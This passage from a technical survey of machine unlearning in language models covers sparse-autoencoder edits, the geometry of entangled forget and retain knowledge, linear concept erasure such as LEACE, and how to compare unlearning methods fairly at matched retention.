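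Subtracting features from the original activation avoids this problem, but if $e$ encodes part of the knowledge to be forgotten, editing the features cannot remove that part.

### Writing sparse edits into the weights

Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, whereas *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains the weights to suppress selected features. It ranks features by how many more tokens activate them in the target corpus than in a benign corpus from the same field, then keeps those whose total activation is also much larger on the target corpus. For biosecurity, the benign corpus is general biology.

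The training uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to each. The loss is a weighted sum of three parts. On target text it penalises the activity of the selected features,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{i \in S}\big[f_i(h_t) + \lambda\,\bar f(h_t)\big],$$

where $\bar f$ is the average activity of all features on that token. On benign text it holds the activations to the original model's, as RMU does. The last part applies the same constraint at the final layer to a small set of ordinary sentences about the topic, 20 for each field, so that the model can still write fluently about infections or malware.

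CRISP trains the selected features toward zero. Farrell and colleagues found no effect when they clamped a single feature to zero, but that edit moves the activation only along $w_i$ and only by the feature's strength. CRISP works on many features across several layers at once, and its training may suppress a feature through any change that pushes it below its threshold, including changes in directions that the dictionary does not list. This flexibility may be why CRISP works, but it also means that the list of suppressed features does not fully describe the edit.

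Wang and colleagues use sparse features to steer an RMU-like training in their method SSPU. They take the dictionary directions of the features most active on forget text and of those least active on it, and compute a basis for each set, $U_{\text{rel}}$ for the relevant and $U_{\text{irr}}$ for the irrelevant subspace. The target for forget activations is a random vector $r$ projected into the irrelevant subspace and scaled to length $\gamma$:

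$$\text{target} = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} r}{\|U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top} r\|}.$$

The loss also includes a retain term like RMU's and a penalty on the part of every weight change $\delta$ that falls outside the relevant subspace, $\|(I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})\,\delta\|^2$. It is meant to push activations in a direction unrelated to the topic while changing the weights only along directions related to the topic.

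Wang and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as perpendicular to all relevant directions, but they compute the two bases separately and do nothing to make them perpendicular. They use 1,024 features, and Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so the overlap could be considerable. They also draw a new $r$ at every step, which made the additive target fail in *Beyond forgetting*. The effect should be different here because the target contains no $h_0$. If the draws are symmetric around zero, the average target is the zero vector, so training shrinks forget activations instead of leaving them in place.

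### Training the dictionary for the task

All these methods take the SAE as given. Zehavi and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE training is itself part of the problem when the request is narrow, such as forgetting one person. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts. Let $E_j$ be the energy of concept $j$, meaning the average squared length of its contribution, and $C_j$ the share of it that the SAE captures. The reconstruction error is then

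$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1 - C_j).$$

Training gains most from capturing concepts with high energy. In one layer of a small Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues compared the three strongest directions of background text with the three strongest directions left in forget text after removing the background ones. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy. At that ratio, capturing 0.3% more of the background helps training as much as capturing the entire forget target. A narrow target may therefore end up blended into broader features, and no selection rule can separate it afterwards.

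Their method, SCALPEL, adds a contrastive loss. It starts by rewriting each forget text in many ways, with paraphrases, new question formats and translation into another language and back, while names, dates and titles stay the same. Tokens from versions of the same target count as positives for one another, and tokens from retained or general text as negatives. For a token $a$, let $A^+$ be the sum of $\exp(\text{sim}/\tau)$ over its positives and $A^-$ the same sum over its negatives, where sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of feature strengths and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is

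$$\ell(a) = -\log\frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}.$$

With one positive, one negative and $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is 0.69 when both similarities are 0.9, and falls to 0.18 when the similarity to the negative drops to 0.1. The SAE thus learns features that activate only on the target, however the text describes it. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into a block for shared structure and a block for targets, and allows edits only to features in the target block.

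Selection then uses the ratio of a feature's average strength on the target to its average strength on background text, with each strength weighted by the length of the feature's dictionary direction. The edit subtracts the selected features' contributions, scaled by a factor $\alpha$, from the original activation (ignoring a rescaling of the coordinates). If every selected feature for a target has a ratio of at least $s$, the average length of the change on background text is at most $\alpha/s$ times the sum of these features' weighted average strengths on the target. In the Qwen experiments, the average ratio of the top features rose from about 1.9 with an ordinary SAE to 24.5 with SCALPEL. The bound does not limit the effect on the model's answers, because a small change in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large change in another direction.

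### What each method needs

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how they work, but all of them need examples of both what to forget and what to keep. "Learned" in the gate column means that the model learns during training when to behave differently.

| Method | Labelled text | Gradients | Trained dictionary | Gate | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Adaptive RMU, RSV, SRMU | Forget and retain text | Through the model | No | Learned | Yes |
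| Difference of means with projection | Forget and retain text | None | No | None | Optional |
| GUARD-IT | Forget and retain text | None | No | Similarity of the query to forget topics | No |
| Static clamping | Forget and retain text, or questions with answers | None, unless gradients select the features | Yes | Each feature, token by token | No |
| Clamp Prime, Refusal Clamp | Forget text and benign text from the same field | None | Yes | Raised threshold, token by token | No |
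| Dynamic guardrails | Forget and retain text | None | Yes | Share of active tokens in the input | No |
| ARIA | Labelled forget and retain responses | For the detector only | Yes | Trained detector | No |
| CRISP | Target text, benign text from the same field, a few fluent sentences | Through the model | Yes | Learned | Yes |
| SSPU | Forget and retain text | Through the model | Yes | Learned | Yes |
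| SCALPEL | Forget text grouped by target and rewritten, retain text, general text | For the dictionary only | Yes, trained on the forget targets | Each feature, token by token | No |

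## Why forgetting damages retained knowledge: theory and a controlled test

All of these methods need examples of what to keep because a model does not store topics in separate places. If two topics share directions in activation space, an edit aimed at one also changes the other. Two vectors are enough to calculate the size of that change.

### Two overlapping directions

Suppose that at one layer a model encodes the forget content along the unit vector $f$ and the retain content along the unit vector $r$. Projecting out $f$ turns $r$ into

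$$r' = r - (f \cdot r)\,f, \qquad \|r'\|^2 = 1 - (f \cdot r)^2 ,$$

so the retain content loses a share $(f \cdot r)^2$ of its squared length. With $f = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 0.6. Removing $f$ leaves $r' = (0, 0.8)$, which has a squared length of 0.64. The edit has cost 36% of $r$.

To spare $r$, one can remove only the part of $f$ at right angles to it:

$$g = f - (f \cdot r)\,r = (0.64, -0.48).$$

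The edit leaves $r$ unchanged because $r$ has no component along $g$. But $f$ becomes $(0.36, 0.48)$, with a squared length of 0.36, so 36% of the forget content remains. This remainder equals $0.6\,r$, which lies entirely along the retain direction, so an edit at right angles to $r$ cannot remove it.

Other choices fall between these extremes. For example, removing the direction halfway between $f$ and $g$ leaves 10% of $f$ and removes 10% of $r$. At a dot product of 0.1, removing all of $f$ removes only 1% of $r$, and protecting all of $r$ leaves only 1% of $f$.

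| $f \cdot r$ | Remove $f$: share of $r$ lost | Remove the halfway direction: share of $f$ left, and of $r$ lost | Remove $g$: share of $f$ left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 10% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 28% | 81% |

These figures hold for projections. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that a different linear map can delete $f$ and keep $r$ exactly, as long as the two are not parallel. But the map must stretch some other vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1 - (f \cdot r)^2}$. In the example, the map that sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0.75\,x_2,\; x_2)$ deletes $f$, keeps $r$, and stretches $(0,1)$ to a length of 1.25. At a dot product of 0.99, the factor is about 7. The map preserves $r$ but distorts whatever else the model encodes nearby, and a real model has many retain directions to protect at once.

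The two-vector picture assumes that the model is linear, that the edit affects one layer, and that each topic has one direction, none of which is quite true. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks in which two features point in opposite directions, so removing one removes both. The edit raised the error on the retained feature from 0.020 to 0.046. A nonlinear output stage could suppress the unwanted feature without changing the error on the retained one. A language model also has many layers, and later ones may hold another copy of what an edit removed. Squared length also doesn't measure accuracy. A later layer that could adapt would recover the retain content at its old strength by multiplying the surviving $(0, 0.8)$ by 1.25, whereas a frozen layer receives a weaker signal.

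Real topics also spread over many directions. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) measured the overlap in Llama-3.1-8B using principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. The 50 strongest components of hazardous biology text carried 36.4% of the variance of the retain text, whereas 50 random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would carry about 1.2% on average. The strongest components corresponded to broad domain words such as "virus" and to very common English words, while weaker ones responded to narrow technical content. An edit along the strongest forget directions therefore affects much of what the model uses for ordinary text.

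### The smallest edit that hides a concept

The theory of linear concept erasure replaces the single direction with a label, such as whether a text is hazardous. A linear reader is a classifier that scores an activation $h$ as $b + w \cdot h$. Activations "linearly guard" the label if no linear reader predicts it better than a constant guess under any convex loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that activations guard the label in this sense exactly when their average is the same for every value of the label.

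One half of the proof shows that when all groups have the same average activation, a linear reader does no better than giving every activation the same score. The reader's average score on a group equals its score on the group's average activation, so every group gets the same average score. Under a convex loss, spread around that average cannot lower the expected loss.

Projecting out the difference of means makes the averages equal, so it already passes this test. But it is usually not the smallest edit that does. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. For a label with two values, the smallest edit, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), reduces to

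$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

Both edits move an activation along $\delta$, but they compute the distance differently. Suppose $\delta = (1,1)$, the overall average is zero, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 1. The projection subtracts $(0.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2)\,\delta$ and LEACE subtracts $(0.1\,h_1 + 0.9\,h_2)\,\delta$. Both make the averages equal, but the average squared change is 5 for the projection and 1.8 for LEACE. LEACE's change is smaller because it gives little weight to the first coordinate, which varies mostly for reasons unrelated to the label. If the activations have equal variance in every direction and no correlations, the two edits are the same, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves for the removal of a steering vector.

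The difference can be large in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older eraser that offers the same guarantee but ignores correlations between coordinates. Predicting words from their frequency alone gives a loss of 2.90. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. Part of LEACE's increase comes from losing part-of-speech information that helps the model predict text. Both methods hide the same labels, so the further 1.5 bits per byte under SAL are most easily explained as collateral damage.

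LEACE minimises the total change without regard to which information matters. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, an eraser that hides the concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a chosen task exactly the same. Like the stretching map above, it works only if the concept and task subspaces share no direction after the activations are rescaled to equal variance.

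A second theorem in the same paper shows a limit to this protection. If a linear reader is retrained on the edited activations without regularisation, its predictions depend only on which subspace the edit deleted, so SPLICE, LEACE and the plain projection all give the same result. The protection helps when the reader stays frozen, as the later layers of a language model do during a run-time edit.

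### Where the guarantee ends

A transformer's later layers can read representations nonlinearly. Suppose hazardous texts are equally likely to have the value $-2$ or $+2$ along some axis, and harmless texts have the value 0. Both groups average zero, so no linear reader beats a constant guess, yet squaring the value separates them perfectly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that none of the linear erasers, including LEACE, stops nonlinear readers from recovering the erased concept. Their own method guards against such readers but loses some other information, though less in models whose representations separate concepts better. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying useful content, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

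Even the linear guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. It also covers the whole population at once, and this can conflict with keeping a related topic. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is unavoidable when the concept and the topic are statistically associated. Take hazardous content as the concept to hide and biology as the topic to keep. Suppose an edit makes hazardous and harmless biology texts equal on average, and does the same for texts on other subjects. The remaining gap between all hazardous and all harmless texts is then

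$$\beta\,(\bar h_{\text{bio}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of biology among hazardous texts minus its share among harmless ones. If hazardous texts are more often about biology, $\beta$ is above zero, and the gap closes only if the model loses the average difference between biology and everything else. An edit that hides the hazard across all texts must therefore either erase that difference or leave the hazard readable within biology. He and colleagues tested the theory on image models. After LEACE, the hidden attribute remained detectable within task groups in all four models they trained readers for on photographs of faces.

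*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds how much information any eraser, linear or not, can preserve. If $X$ is the original representation and $A$ the concept, perfect erasure can keep at most $H(X \mid A)$, the uncertainty about $X$ that remains when $A$ is known. For example, with eight equally likely representations, four for each value of a yes-or-no concept, $X$ carries 3 bits and an eraser can keep at most 2, losing the one bit that encodes the concept. The bound therefore does not require any loss beyond the concept, though an actual eraser may lose more. The proof assumes a finite set of representations, each occurring under only one value of the concept.

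### Six models that differ in entanglement

The geometry implies that unlearning should do more damage where forget and retain knowledge overlap more. Earlier evidence is consistent with this but does not isolate overlap as the cause. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) found that all the unlearning algorithms it tested did worse when the forget and retain sets were closer together in a model's representations, but it varied the overlap by choosing different data. In image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that one erasure method scored 31.96 on neighbouring concepts for "castle", which had a measured entanglement of 0.27, and only 1.81 for "dog", which had an entanglement of 0.89. But dogs and castles differ in many other ways that could affect how well a concept survives.

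Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms the same. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, used only for testing, and the remaining articles formed the retain set.

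To vary the entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training technique designed to confine a topic to chosen parameters. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. While SGTM was on, biology articles updated only the reserved parameters. For a random 10% of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parameters so the model learned to predict those articles without them. The remaining 90% updated the whole model.

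The six models used SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. SGTM was originally designed to delete the reserved part after training, but Wybitul and colleagues left that part in place and gave the unlearning algorithms no information about it.

They then checked whether the training had worked. They averaged each model's final-layer activations over each of 1,024 test articles per comparison and measured how far apart the biology and retain articles were. By all three measures they used, more SGTM meant more separation. The largest change came between 40% and 60% SGTM, so the models are closer to two clusters than to an evenly spaced series. As a control, they measured the separation between the retain and adjacent sets, which SGTM treats alike. That separation also grew, though three to four times less, probably because medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled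 biology.

Each model then went through three kinds of unlearning:

- Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict retain text well and forget text badly, with more weight on forget tokens it predicts confidently.
- Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) trains on retain text while pushing the weights away from their starting values. Its loss contains no forget text.
- RMU has its random target at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7.

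Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings for each method, with five random seeds per setting. They plotted how much the loss on forget and retain text rose relative to the same model before unlearning, and compared the models where the forget loss had risen by 0.4. At that point, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next words of a biology article has fallen by about a third.

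| Method | Retain cost of the most disentangled models, relative to the 0% model | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | None; the 0% model had the highest cost at every level of forgetting |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower | The standard errors of the six curves overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | The 20% model did as well as the disentangled ones |

In the two-vector picture, halving the overlap would cut the damage fourfold, for example from 36% at a dot product of 0.6 to 9% at 0.3. Nobody measured this dot product in these models, so the results agree with the picture only on the direction of the effect, not its size. RMU also did very little damage, about a hundredth of WDR's, and its six curves on the adjacent topics showed no clear order.

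The design rules out two explanations that a correlation cannot. The biology topic and its articles were the same in all six models, so the difference cannot come from some topics being harder to forget. Each method also used the same range of settings on every model, so the difference cannot come from a better algorithm or better settings. Something about the trained model itself changed how much forgetting damaged retained knowledge.

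It is less certain whether entanglement alone is the cause. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties too. For example, SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of parameters, so a method that changes weights could do less damage simply because most of the relevant weights do nothing else. Separating the two explanations would require models that differ in overlap but spread biology knowledge across equally many parameters. The test also covers only one topic, in models far smaller than those in common use. Still, it is much stronger evidence than the earlier correlations, and the effect is large for two of the three methods.

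### Removing shared directions from the update

A developer with a finished model cannot go back and train it to be less entangled, but can change the unlearning update. Consider one weight matrix $W$ that receives the activation $a$ from a forget example. If $g$ is the gradient at the matrix's output and $\eta$ the step size, training changes the weights by $-\eta\,g\,a^{\top}$. For any other input $a'$, the output then changes by

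$$-\eta\,g\,a^{\top}a' = -\eta\,(a \cdot a')\,g .$$

An update computed from one fact therefore disturbs another in proportion to how much their activations overlap. With $a = f$ and $a' = r$ from the earlier example, the retain input receives 60% of the change intended for the forget input. If the part of $a$ along $r$ is subtracted first, the retain input receives none of the change and the forget input still receives 64%.

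In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) measured this overlap in a small Llama model by comparing the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" with the updates for other facts. Judging by the similarity of the updates, it also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, and more distant facts, such as Napoleon being French, around 10% as strongly. The two sentences about capitals share almost everything except the country, so most of the update acts on what they have in common.

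CIR removes the common part first. At each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), the method records the incoming activations and the output gradients over the forget texts. It then computes their means and principal components, and for every token it projects out the mean and the strongest components:

$$\tilde a = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = \tilde a - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\tilde a \cdot p_i)\,p_i .$$

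Here $\hat m$ is the mean scaled to length one and the $p_i$ are the components. Sondej and Yang treat gradients the same way. They remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, compute the weight update from what is left, and recompute the components after each pass through the data. This removes the shared part only from the training signal and does not edit the model's activations at run time.

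The method relies on the assumption that what the forget texts have in common is irrelevant to the particular facts. Sondej and Yang consider this reasonable for facts, which are specific and rare, but doubtful for tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may be common across texts.

*Geometric-Disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) instead filters the finished weight update, keeping only the part of the forget update orthogonal to the retain gradients. This leaves the retain loss unchanged for a small enough step. In the example of the capitals, Sondej and Yang compared masking single weights with masking whole rows and columns, which correspond to entries of the gradients and activations. Damage to the Spanish fact was 33% of the intended effect on a rephrased French fact when they masked single weights, and 5% when they masked rows and columns. They work on activations and gradients because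 of this result, though it is only one example.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with filtered WMDP questions, 112 on biology and 165 on cybersecurity in the final comparison. They stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on other facts from the same field and recorded its best accuracy afterwards. The two rival methods, Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point at the 0.1% limit, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit for those methods to 3%. Even with the stricter limit, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better rival on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity.

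The rivals were allowed more damage to general text than CIR, so that damage does not explain CIR's lead. But the ratios mostly reflect how little the rivals achieved. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a rival that achieved an eightieth of CIR's drop lowered it by at most 1.25 points. CIR also used a new loss, which could account for part of the gain. A separate comparison on the cybersecurity questions keeps the Circuit Breakers loss and adds only the collapse, with the same 0.5% limit on damage and no retain training. In the best range of layers, the collapse lowered accuracy after the attack from 57.2% to 43.7%, and the new loss lowered it further to 37.4%. The collapse helped in all five ranges of layers tested.

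The successor method, RepSelect, reduces the strongest components instead of deleting them. Sondej and colleagues compared it with five methods, including RMU, on three models and five datasets. All runs had the same limit on how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text could drift. After a fine-tuning attack, RepSelect's drop in the probability of the unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best rival in each of the 15 model-dataset combinations. Without reducing those components, the method failed to unlearn within the drift limit.

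Their later experiments favoured a variant that takes the components from the retain set and divides each by its variance there. A short calculation gives the reason. Let $q$ be the direction that promotes forgetting fastest and $\Sigma_r$ the covariance of the retain activations. To gain as much forgetting $q \cdot u$ as possible from an update $u$ at a fixed retain cost $u^{\top}\Sigma_r u$, one should choose

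$$u \propto \Sigma_r^{-1} q .$$

The inverse covariance has the same role in LEACE, where it determines how far to move each activation. In both cases, directions that vary a lot on other text get little weight, even if they carry much of the forget signal.

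## What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Every unlearning method has at least one parameter that controls its strength, such as RMU's coefficient, a clamp value or the number of training steps. Increasing the strength usually removes more of the target knowledge but also does more damage to the model's other capabilities. Each choice of strength gives one pair of forget and retain scores, called an operating point, which depends on that choice as much as on the method.

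### Why one pair of scores cannot rank two methods

Suppose a model scores 44% on four-option forget questions and 58% on MMLU. (*CALIBURN* (2026) reports similar scores for Zephyr-7B, with 44.0% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and 58.1% on MMLU.) Method A lowers these scores to 28% and 52%, and method B lowers them to 34% and 57%. A forgets more but also loses more accuracy on MMLU. If someone then weakens A until its MMLU score is also 57%, its forget score rises to 38%, above B's 34%.

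Guessing earns 25%, so the original model has 19 points of above-chance knowledge to lose.

| Model | Forget questions | MMLU | Above-chance forget knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 58% | – |
| Method A | 28% | 52% | 16 of 19 points, 84% |
| Method B | 34% | 57% | 10 of 19 points, 53% |
| Method A, weakened | 38% | 57% | 6 of 19 points, 32% |

For anyone who needs an MMLU score of 57%, B is the better method, although A's original forget score looked far more impressive.

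Combining the two scores into one number does not solve the problem. *CALIBURN* adds up the changes, which gives A 16 − 6 = 10 and B 10 − 1 = 9. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) subtracts the share of retained performance lost from the share of forget performance removed, which gives A 66 and B 50 when the shares are computed from above-chance performance. A wins both times, but each formula fixes how much damage a given amount of forgetting is worth, and a user may not share that weighting. Shares do help when models start at different levels, since a final forget score of 0.2 is excellent for a model that began at 0.9 and mediocre for one that began at 0.4. A combined score can also reward too much forgetting. In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark suite, a score built only from memorisation and utility ranked Gradient Difference first on TOFU because that method easily over-unlearns.

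Running each method at many strengths and plotting all the operating points is more informative. A method's frontier consists of the points that none of its other settings beats on both scores. If B's frontier is better than A's everywhere, B is the better method, but frontiers can cross. The example shows which method is better at an MMLU score of 57%, but not at other scores. If B, made stronger, scored 30% on the forget questions at an MMLU score of 52%, A would be better there. *Forget What Comes Next* reports frontiers over all runs because any rule for picking one setting per method can itself change the ranking.

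### Mixing weights until retention is equal

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheaper way to match retention. They mix the weights of the original model, $\theta_0$, with those of the unlearned model, $\theta_u$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u .$$

If a weight was 2.0 before unlearning and 3.0 afterwards, $\alpha = 0.4$ gives a mixed weight of 2.4. They look for the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixed model keeps a set share of the original retain score, 95% for the small model Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. Retention is then roughly equal, so they compare only the forget scores.

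Their score is extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75.

In one test, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of TOFU's authors. Its extraction strength for those authors was 0.77 before unlearning. After mixing, the score was still 0.70 for gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict forget text badly. It was 0.40 for RMU, 0.11 for NPO (a gentler relative of gradient ascent) and 0.10 for KL, an older method that adds a penalty to gradient ascent for changing predictions on retain text. Without mixing, gradient ascent had scored near zero on both forget and retain data, so it seemed to forget because it had wrecked the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that well-tuned older methods can compete with newer ones.

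However, the methods were only loosely matched. Retain scores after mixing ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, or 86% to 94% of the original 0.83, so some fell below the 90% floor. This is possibly because the search, as they write it, returns the last $\alpha$ it tried, even if that $\alpha$ didn't meet the floor. Gradient ascent had the highest retain score, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. RMU had the lowest and still forgot less than KL and NPO, so the loose matching cannot explain its poor result. The choice of layer might explain it, since they applied RMU at layer 21 of 32, and Huu-Tien and colleagues found that RMU works less well in later layers.

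Wang and colleagues argue against tuning each method until its retention reaches the target, because small changes in settings cause large jumps in behaviour, each method has different settings to tune, and every attempt needs a new training run. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that the training loss is also a poor guide, because it changes steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then worsens. One training run on a one-billion-parameter Llama model took them 10 to 20 minutes, whereas measuring extraction strength took about three seconds, so trying many mixtures is much faster than training many models.

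Mixing works only if the model behaves sensibly along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so this isn't guaranteed. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss along the line for 42 models unlearned with Gradient Difference, NPO, RMU or the paper's own pruning method, and found no bump for any of them. Four models made with an older pruning method had bumps of between 0.08 and 0.39. Mixing with such a model could give a result worse than both of the models being mixed.

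Mixing may also understate how much a method can forget, because a run trained more gently from the start might forget more at the same retention than a strong run weakened by mixing. The mixed result is therefore only a lower bound on what the method can achieve. And because $\alpha$ stops at 1, mixing can only weaken a method's effect. If a method keeps 99% of the retain score when the floor is 90%, mixing can't trade the extra retention for more forgetting. Since the ranking may also depend on the floor, *GRU* (2025) repeats the comparison at 85%, 90% and 95%.

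### Matching edits made at run time

Mixing weights cannot weaken a run-time edit, because the edit leaves the weights unchanged and every value of $\alpha$ gives back the unedited model. The natural substitute is to scale the edit. If the full edit changes an activation from $h$ to $h + \Delta$, a weaker version changes it to $h + \alpha\Delta$.

For the projection of a direction $d$, scaling and mixing agree exactly. Mixing a weight matrix $W$ with its projected version gives

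$$(1-\alpha)W + \alpha(I - dd^{\top})W = (I - \alpha\,dd^{\top})W ,$$

which removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the component.

Clamping is less simple because the edit can be weakened in two ways, which give different operating points. In the earlier example, a clamp at −20 subtracted 25 units from a feature of strength 5. Scaling that edit by 0.1 subtracts 2.5 units and leaves the feature at half its strength. Moving the clamp value towards zero cannot leave the feature at half strength, because even a clamp at zero subtracts all 5 units. A gate adds a third control, its threshold, which changes how many inputs receive the edit but not how large the edit is.

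Varying the strength of an edit applied at run time requires no training. Turani and colleagues chose GUARD-IT's layer and strength by evaluating ten strengths at each layer they considered. Tracing the whole forget-retain frontier is therefore practical for these methods, which makes reporting only a single point harder to justify.

### A method with no clean operating point

Some methods may offer no setting worth using. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tried to make it forget three areas of the MATH test (counting and probability, geometry, and number theory) while keeping its ability in the other areas and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They compared gradient ascent on all parameters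 with their own method, MAST, which updates only 96 of the 112 attention matrices and favours those that reinforcement learning changed most. Each cell below gives the number of correct answers on the 150 target questions, 200 other MATH questions and 256 GSM8K questions, in that order.

| Learning rate (millionths) | All parameters | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45, 77, 188 | 45, 77, 188 |
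| 3 | 42, 80, 184 | 41, 79, 188 |
| 5 | 22, 56, 172 | 37, 76, 190 |
| 7 | 0, 7, 13 | 37, 78, 185 |
| 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 71, 182 |
| 15 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 12, 58 |

The full update goes from almost no forgetting to heavy damage between learning rates of 3 and 5, and the model collapses at 7. Adding training on retain questions did not help because, at a strength that preserved the other scores, the model still answered 44 target questions correctly. Judged only by the target scores at a learning rate of 5, the full update looks better, with 22 against MAST's 37.

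However, Zhou and colleagues tried nothing between 3 and 5. Mixing the weights from the run at 5 with the original weights could fill that gap with little compute. Their sweep therefore shows that the learning rate is too coarse a control for this method, but not that the method has no good operating point. MAST is not always selective either. On a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, its chosen setting lowered the target score by 6 percentage points and the score on other MATH questions by 8.5 points.

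### Other differences between methods

Even at equal retention, one method may do better because its retain data was better. Some of the methods compared with RMU use no retain text, so *CALIBURN* runs RMU both with and without it. The choice of text matters too. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that methods other than RMU had trouble with WMDP's own corpora and with Wikipedia text, especially in biology. It suggests that the forget and retain texts differ in many ways besides their topic, so a method can reach a low training loss by using those other differences to tell the texts apart, while the test score barely falls.

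Retain data can also resemble the retention test. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, studied LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They trained it with a term that preserves its answers to 461 MMLU questions, and measured retention on 14,042 other MMLU questions. They acknowledge that the four existing methods in their comparison, including RMU, lack this term. They also trained a model with all the retention terms and no forgetting term. Its scores stayed within 0.1 points of the original model's, so the larger changes in their other models come from the forgetting term.

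The layer and the token positions should also be the same. An edit often has a larger effect at an early layer. In the file format that Khoriaty and colleagues propose for sharing SAE edits, "add" changes every token, while "clamp" changes only the tokens on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 2 tokens of a 40-token question, "add" changes 20 times as many positions as "clamp".

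An edit that acts on more directions can change more of the activation. On average, 64 random directions capture 64 times as much of an activation's squared length as one does. A method that suppresses 64 SAE features therefore needs a control with 64 directions.

Equal size is harder to define. One can match the total length of the edit over all tokens, its length at each token, or its effect on the model's predictions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that this choice can change the result of a comparison. They kept a fixed group of SAE features, computed the feature strengths in two ways, and tested whether the two edits had the same effect on grammatical choices, such as "is" or "are". Across 304 inputs to a Llama model, the first edit switched the preferred word in 175 cases. When the second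 edit had the same total length, it missed 11 of these switches and added one. When it had the same effect on the next-word distribution, it matched the first edit's choice every time. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length at each token gave the closest agreement. Matching on predictions has the drawback of using the model's output on the inputs being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic.

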